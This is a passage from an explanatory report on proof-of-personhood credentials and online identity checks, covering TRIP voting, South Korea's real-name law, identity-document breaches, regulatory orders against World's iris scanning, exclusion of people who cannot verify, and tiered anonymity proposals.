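Voting researchers have a cleverer answer, which is to let people cheat the buyer. Merino and Ford (2025), in *Coercion-Resistant E-voting and Proof of Personhood*, describe a system called TRIP, in which people enrol in person:

1. Each person enters a private booth and uses a machine to print one real credential and any number of fake ones.
2. The order in which the machine prints the parts shows which credential is real. The person sees this but can't prove it to anyone later.
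3. Every credential appears to work when someone votes with it.
4. The counting system shuffles the encrypted votes to hide who cast them, then discards those from fake credentials.

Someone under pressure from an employer or a spouse can hand over a fake credential and vote freely with the real one. In a user study, 96% of participants understood what fake credentials were for and 76% made at least one, but only 53% said they would do so in real life. About a quarter had experienced voter coercion or knew someone who had.

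If 53% of sellers handed over a fake, an operator paying $2 per credential would spend about $4.26 for each real vote, which a well-funded operator could easily afford. The system would be much stronger if people printed fakes to sell. With nine fakes for every real credential, each real vote would cost the operator $20, and the operator still couldn't tell which credentials were real. But a seller who supports the operator's cause, or feels bound by the bargain, could hand over the real one anyway.

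This protection works for secret ballots but not for public posts. An operator that rents an account to publish messages can check whether they appear on the forum. The operator can also check votes if the platform shows running totals. For example, it could use 100 purchased credentials to vote for an obscure post and see how far the score rises. To prevent this, a platform would have to hide totals until voting closed and avoid very small polls. Everyone would also have to travel to a supervised booth. These requirements would suit an annual election of moderators better than the ranking of daily news.

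### Making the organiser disclose

None of these measures addresses volunteers who sincerely approve each post. Kunst and colleagues therefore want the law to apply to the organisation that runs the app. It would have to register like a political campaign group, and disclose its funding and purpose, if it met all three of these conditions:

- It writes, substantially drafts or selects the messages that users post.
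- It directs users from the centre, deciding when they post and whom they target.
- A political client pays it to do so.

Volunteers would not have to register or prove that they had written their own posts. A shared calendar that reminds union members to write to their representatives would not be covered, because it supplies no text. The proposal would cover a company like LogiVote, but it would miss a party that built its own tool or a free app funded by a rich supporter, because no client would be paying. Removing the payment condition would close that gap, but it would also cover the tenants' union, which might then have to file the same paperwork as a national campaign. A spending threshold could exempt the union.

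Existing law covers only part of this. Kunst and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of some AI-written text on matters of public interest but exempts text that a person has reviewed, and a volunteer's quick approval or light edit at the hub might qualify. EU rules on political advertising, most of which have applied since October 2025, partly address coordinated campaigns.

Platforms could also slow posting from such apps, which would annoy volunteers and could burden people who need AI to write. Platforms could ask users to label coordinated campaigns, but a hub with 5,000 volunteers could have them vote on the labels too. Disclosure works best on companies that advertise openly, sell through app stores and have customers to lose. A foreign intelligence service would ignore the register, so platforms would have to find its volunteers by the timing of their posts and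 their connections, as platforms already try to do with fake accounts.

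## Privacy and exclusion when people must prove they are human

All members of a verified forum have to pass a check that they are human, even though most would never rent out their accounts. Some give up privacy to pass, and people who can't pass are shut out of the forum.

A check can harm privacy in four ways:

- Identification: somebody learns the legal name behind an account.
- Linking: somebody connects a person's accounts or visits in different places, with or without learning the name.
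- Leaks: an organisation stores evidence from the check, and thieves or careless staff let it out.
- Self-censorship: people stay silent because they fear one of the other harms, whether or not the fear is justified.

Suppose a nurse complains about unsafe staffing under a nickname on a health workers' forum and also uses a dating site. Her hospital could identify her by getting her name from the forum. Even without her name, it could link her accounts by learning that one person runs both, then identify her from her photograph on the dating site. If the forum stores a copy of the passport she used to prove she is human, that copy could leak years after she leaves. She may never post if she suspects that any of this might happen.

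A personhood credential deals with some of these harms much better than others.

| Harm | What the credential prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The site receives no name | Posts, photographs and network addresses can reveal one |
| Linking | Sites can't match the codes they receive | Sites can still track browsers and network addresses |
| Leaks | The site holds no documents | The issuer may hold an enrolment record |
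| Self-censorship | A well-informed user has less to fear | Many users won't know or believe that the system is private |

Adler and colleagues stress that people will speak freely only if they feel anonymous as well as are anonymous. They also warn that if credentials are awkward to use, companies may steer people towards easier checks that reveal more about them.

A government can't force an issuer to hand over a record of someone's visits if the issuer never had one. But it can demand the list of people who enrolled, or order the issuer to refuse credentials to the government's critics. It can also change the law so that a check people accepted for one purpose is used for another, which cryptography can't prevent.

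### South Korea's real-name rule

The main natural experiment took place in South Korea, where large websites had to verify the identity of anyone who posted on a public board between July 2007 and August 2012. Most sites relied on credit-rating agencies, which checked details such as the person's name and resident registration number, a 13-digit identifier given to each citizen. Readers still saw only a nickname.

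The site had to keep the identity record while the post was up and for six months afterwards. In its ruling on Article 44-5, the Constitutional Court of Korea (2012) pointed out that the site might keep the record forever if nobody deleted the post.

The rule also expanded from an earlier, narrower version for election discussions. The 2007 law applied to portals with at least 300,000 daily users and news sites with at least 200,000, 35 websites in all. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of service, and the number of websites covered rose to 153.

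Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, counted swear words on two political forums in the 60 days before and after the law took effect. One was a big portal's forum, which used nicknames. The other was a newspaper's forum, which had always displayed real names, so the law changed little there. Cho and Kim made the same comparison around the end of July 2006, when there was no law.

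| Share of posts with swear words | 60 days before | 60 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing on the nickname forum fell by 28% when the law took effect in 2007, after rising in the same months of 2006. Swearing on the real-name forum barely changed in 2007. This suggests that the law had some effect, but caution is needed because swearing on the real-name forum fell in 2006 without any new law, and by more percentage points than on the nickname forum in 2007 (last row).

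It is also unclear whose behavior changed. In the totals, the improvement came mainly from frequent posters. But when Cho and Kim followed individuals who had used swear words before the law took effect, occasional posters became less likely to swear again and frequent posters more likely. The law may have changed who posted as well as how people behaved.

The number of people posting on the nickname forum hardly changed in the first three weeks, though daily posts fell from 462 to 388. Over six months, posts more than doubled, probably because a presidential election was approaching. So although the share of posts with swear words fell to 3.26%, the number of such posts rose from about 1,025 a month to 1,351. In *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet*, Cho (2013) likewise found a short-term dip in participation and no long-term effect.

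A study by the Korean regulator is less favourable to the law. It found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Poynter (2012). Both findings can be right, because a list of swear words misses calmly worded lies about people, and two forums can't represent every website in the country.

### The breach and the ruling

In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. Together the two sites had about 35 million users, in a country of roughly 50 million people. AP's *SKorea* (2011) reported that the stolen data included names, email addresses and national identity numbers. The company had encoded the identity numbers and passwords, according to The Korea Times.

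The real-name law made the breach worse, according to Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users*, which describes the government's plan to drop the rule soon afterwards. But the law doesn't deserve all the blame, because most large Korean websites were already verifying identities at sign-up before 2007, as Cho and Kim note.

A leak of this kind violates the victims' privacy and also weakens the check itself, because anyone who has a stranger's name and number may be able to pass as that stranger. A credential avoids this problem if the secret never leaves the user's phone, because a thief who hacks the site finds nothing that could be used to pass the check.

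On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and rejected the claim that the rule was censorship before publication. But it found that the state had less intrusive options, such as tracing network addresses after an offence and removing illegal posts. It also saw no evidence that defamatory posts had fallen significantly, and it noted that the rule drove Korean users to foreign websites. The judges reasoned that a few abusers did not justify restricting everyone else, and that people unsure of what the law prohibited would probably say nothing.

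The ruling did not end the matter. Identity checks for election posts on news sites survived until January 2021, when the court struck them down too in its *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). The same year, legislators considered a partial return of identification for commenters. Civic groups objected that websites would have to collect identity information again, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Can We Reduce 'Akple'?*

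South Korea's experience with its real-name rule applies only partly to anonymous credentials. The rule was meant to deter abuse by reminding people that the police could find them. A credential that hides its holder's name leaves only the threat of a ban, so it might not reduce swearing at all. The studies also did not measure whether the rule stopped one operator from running many accounts. A good credential should greatly reduce the harm from stored documents. Some people would still be excluded and others would still leave for foreign sites, because both problems come from demanding any proof at all.

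### Leaked documents and shared checkers

Websites still collect identity documents, often to check ages. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that attackers who had breached a customer-service contractor might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had the photographs because it handled users' appeals against decisions about their age. Appeals protect people whom an automated check has wrongly rejected, but in this case they also exposed those people to the most serious leak.

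Many websites hire the same few companies to do their checks. One of them, Persona, has checked ages or identities for Reddit, Roblox and LinkedIn. Korean websites depended on credit-rating agencies in much the same way.

Suppose 20 websites each hold a million people's documents and each has a 2% chance of a breach in any year. On average, breaches would expose 400,000 people's documents a year. If one company holds all 20 million records and also has a 2% chance of a breach, the average is the same, but a single breach exposes every record. The company may protect its records better than a small forum would, but it may also be able to see that the same person has joined a gambling site and a support group, which neither site could discover alone. Deleting each document straight after the check would reduce both risks.

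### Orders against World's iris scans

World has met regulators who object to how it collects its iris scans. Kenya became the first country to suspend the project in August 2023, about a week after its launch, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Kenya becomes the first country to suspend Sam Altman's Worldcoin A.I.-crypto scheme*. Several other authorities have since gone further:

- Germany: in December 2024 Bavaria's regulator ordered the company to delete data and give users an unlimited right to erasure, according to OECD's *Worldcoin's iris-scanning AI halted over GDPR privacy breaches* (2024).
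- Thailand: in November 2025 the regulator banned the exchange of iris scans for cryptocurrency and ordered the deletion of 1.2 million scans. The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025) adds that Brazil and the Philippines had already imposed bans.
- Colombia: in October 2025 the regulator ordered a permanent closure and the deletion of iris templates. Nearly two million people had registered, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. The order became final on 18 June 2026, after the companies lost their appeal, as Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation* (2026) explains.
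- Spain: the regulator halted the scans in 2024 and issued a warning on 13 February 2026, days before a planned relaunch in Barcelona. The warning is preventive and does not find that the company broke the law, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026). Three days later the regulator said the relaunch had been postponed, MLex (2026) reported.

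These orders concern the collection and handling of biometric data, so they don't settle whether a website may ask users for anonymous proof that they are human. A credential based on a passport or on attending a gathering in a town hall would raise different legal questions.

World says it has redesigned the system. The warning by Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD (2026), quotes the company as saying that users now keep their own biometric data and that a method called anonymised multi-party computation can check for duplicates without storing sensitive personal data.

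Methods of this kind split each code into pieces that look random. To split the digit 7 among three organisations, for example, a computer could pick 4 and 8 at random and then choose 5, because the three add up to 17, which ends in 7. Any two organisations that combined their pieces would learn nothing about the original digit. The organisations can still work together to compare a new code with the old ones.

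A thief who breaks into one organisation therefore learns nothing useful. But the system as a whole must still be able to check whether someone has enrolled before, or it could not guarantee that each person enrols only once. A government that scanned a dissident's eye and could compel all the organisations to cooperate might learn whether the dissident had enrolled. In *The iris business in Latin America* (2026), Lucía Camacho of the digital rights group Derechos Digitales objects more broadly that companies find it easier to evade data protection authorities when they transform personal data into other kinds of information.

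A right to erasure also conflicts with limiting each person to one credential. If Ann has her iris code erased and enrols again, she gets a second credential, free of her old bans. The issuer can cancel the first credential when it erases the code, but any forum account she opened with it stays open unless the forum checks again. The issuer can prevent a second enrolment by keeping some data it can recognise her by, but then the erasure is incomplete.

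### Who cannot get through

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions, according to World Bank figures that Adler and colleagues cited in 2024. A credential based on state records would exclude most of these people at first, while one that didn't depend on documents could give some of them access to services they can't use now.

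Refugees may have documents from a state that no longer recognises them, or may have lost their papers on the way. A refugee who asks the old country's embassy for a new document may reveal where they live. Adler and colleagues want credentials to survive a change of citizenship or residence, and they point out that the fear of losing access can itself be a burden.

Identity checks can exclude even legal residents. South Korea's rule shut out foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no registration number, and the Constitutional Court held that this denied them their freedom of expression entirely. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) reports that foreign residents struggled to use both government and commercial websites for the same reason.

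Some people are excluded because they lack the equipment that verification requires. In *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation* (2025), Ide and Sharma reviewed 15 systems for verifying people and found that several needed good lighting and a suitable camera. Estonia's digital identity depends on a smart card and the hardware to read it. World's app asked users to connect a Google Drive account for backup, and users confused by this request could be left unable to recover their accounts. Someone who shares a phone with relatives may be unable to keep a credential to themselves.

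Almost any single method of proving that someone is human can exclude people with certain disabilities. A blind person can't solve a picture puzzle, and someone who is both deaf and blind can't switch to the audio version. A liveness check that asks people to turn their heads excludes some people with paralysis. Manual work can also wear down fingerprints. One of Ide and Sharma's interviewees said this had happened to their father, a construction worker.

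Even people without such difficulties often fail CAPTCHAs. Ide and Sharma cite a study in which only 48.5% of people solved one on the first attempt. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 14% of people would fail three times in a row. In reality, some people would fail much more often than others, because someone who can't see the picture will fail every time.

Offering several methods of proof excludes fewer people. India's Aadhaar system records ten fingerprints, two irises and a face, so a person with worn fingertips can use their eyes instead. This also gives the state more biometric data about everyone. A platform could instead let each person choose one method, but then someone could enroll twice by using a different method each time.

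Each added requirement can also exclude more people. Suppose a check needs a document, which 10% of people lack, a suitable phone, which another 10% lack, and a face scan, which fails for 5%. The check would exclude 10% of the population if these problems overlapped as much as possible, and 23% if they were unrelated. Poor and elderly people often have several of these problems at once, so the total would probably lie between these figures, with much of the burden falling on people who already struggle to use online services.

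Some people could enrol but won't. A dissident may distrust the state, a foreign company and any local organisation the state could pressure. Offering five issuers doesn't help someone who has good reason to avoid all five. Platforms can roughly estimate how many people lack documents, but they have little evidence of how many stay away out of fear.

### What users say they want

Ide and Sharma also interviewed 23 people in October 2024, nearly all of them in the United States or Europe. They showed each person a video about personhood credentials, discussed six situations with them, such as opening a bank account or joining a social network, and asked them to sketch a better system.

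Participants mostly preferred credentials based on government documents, and they trusted governments most as issuers, followed by non-profit organisations. For social media, however, some accepted private companies as issuers, and one said of a government credential, "i am not fool to allow govt to another layer of surveillance." The most trusted issuer may therefore be unwelcome on the platforms that most need to count people.

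Participants also worried about concentrated power and about how anonymous they would really be. One had heard of World ID and assumed the company must keep something from the scan if it could recognise her later. She preferred email because she knew what information she was giving away. Another found fingerprints acceptable but faces too revealing, because street cameras could track people by their faces. But a woman who earned money from online surveys hoped verification would stop bots from taking her places in them.

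Suggestions included credentials that expire after a set time, random biometric checks and blocking the use of credentials from unfamiliar places. Location blocks would make a stolen credential less useful but would lock out travellers and refugees.

The sample can't show how common these opinions are. It was small, and 87% of participants had a university degree and 65% had a background in technology. All of them had already used services that required verification, so the study missed people excluded by such checks. If even this group was unsure what the technology revealed, a clear explanation on a website probably won't be enough to reassure everyone else.

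### Demanding identity only from large accounts

A platform could spare most people by checking only accounts with a large audience. Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins (2025), in *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes*, want governments to require three tiers, based on a score for each account's reach:

1. Small accounts keep full pseudonymity.
2. Accounts with a moderate audience prove their legal identity to the platform, which keeps it private. Their posts also wait for a short cooling-off period.
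3. The largest accounts face independent fact-checking of political, health and financial claims before the platform spreads them widely.

The argument is that someone who reaches millions has power like a broadcaster's and should have similar responsibilities. Khachaturov and colleagues point out that Reddit's volunteer moderators already impose stricter conditions as communities grow. A small community may require 50 points of "karma", which users earn from other people's votes, while a top one may require over 1,000. This is good evidence that communities accept rules that depend on size, but weaker evidence for identity checks, because a karma requirement doesn't reveal anyone's name.

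China requires real-name registration for certain accounts with more than 500,000 followers, and some users closed their accounts because they feared surveillance. Khachaturov and colleagues acknowledge this danger and propose court oversight, encryption, limits on how long platforms keep the records, and logs of who has looked at them. These safeguards could work in a country with independent courts, but a government that ignores its courts could also disregard the safeguards.

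Under the proposal, a single post that crosses the threshold also moves the whole account up a tier, even if the account has few followers. If the nurse's complaint spread to 100,000 people, the platform would demand her identity just when her employer most wanted to know it. An opponent could trigger the demand on purpose by buying 100,000 fake views. That would cost about $250 at the average price in the NATO StratCom test described earlier, a quarter of a cent per view.

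An operator with many accounts can avoid the rule by keeping each one small. If the threshold were 10,000 followers, 1,000 accounts with 5,000 followers each could reach up to five million people without anyone proving an identity. The rule therefore puts more pressure on a single popular writer than on someone running a Sybil attack. A platform could ask large accounts for an anonymous credential instead of a name, or let the nurse stay anonymous if she accepts that the platform will stop recommending her post to strangers.

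### Protecting anonymous speech or getting people used to checks

Adler and colleagues argue that anonymous proofs that a user is human protect pseudonymous speech. If AI-run accounts overwhelm a forum, its owner may start asking for passports, and an anonymous proof is a less intrusive option. A nurse who posts a complaint under a pseudonym could even gain credibility, since readers would know that a real person had written it, though not that she was a nurse.

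The opposing argument is that an easy check gets people used to proving something before they speak. Once millions of people press a "prove you are a person" button every day, a government could require the button to send an age, a nationality or a name as well. Few users would notice, because the screen might look almost the same. South Korea's rule spread from election discussions to 153 websites within a few years. But the court later struck it down, so such expansion is not automatic and can be reversed.

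Making the check optional weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Adler and colleagues admit that readers may discount people who choose not to verify, or even dismiss what they say as disinformation. According to Khachaturov and colleagues, Britain's Online Safety Act requires the largest services to let adults filter out unverified users. That gives readers a useful choice, but if most of them used the filter, an unverified dissident would reach only a very small audience.

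Much of the disagreement depends on what websites would do without anonymous credentials. For example, ten sites might now demand passports while 200 ask only for an email address. If credentials replaced passports at all ten, those sites' members would gain a lot of privacy. If 50 of the other 200 sites then began to require credentials, their members would have to enrol for the first time, and some couldn't. Neither side can yet show which change would be larger.

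A law could protect anonymity by prohibiting sites that accept anonymous proofs from also asking for names. Platforms could limit what they use the proofs for. Adler and colleagues expect less exclusion if people need a credential only for extra features, not for the basic service. A forum might require a credential to vote on its rules but let anyone read and let unverified accounts post a few times a day. The nurse could then publish her complaint without getting a credential. The forum would still need neutral rules for its unverified accounts.
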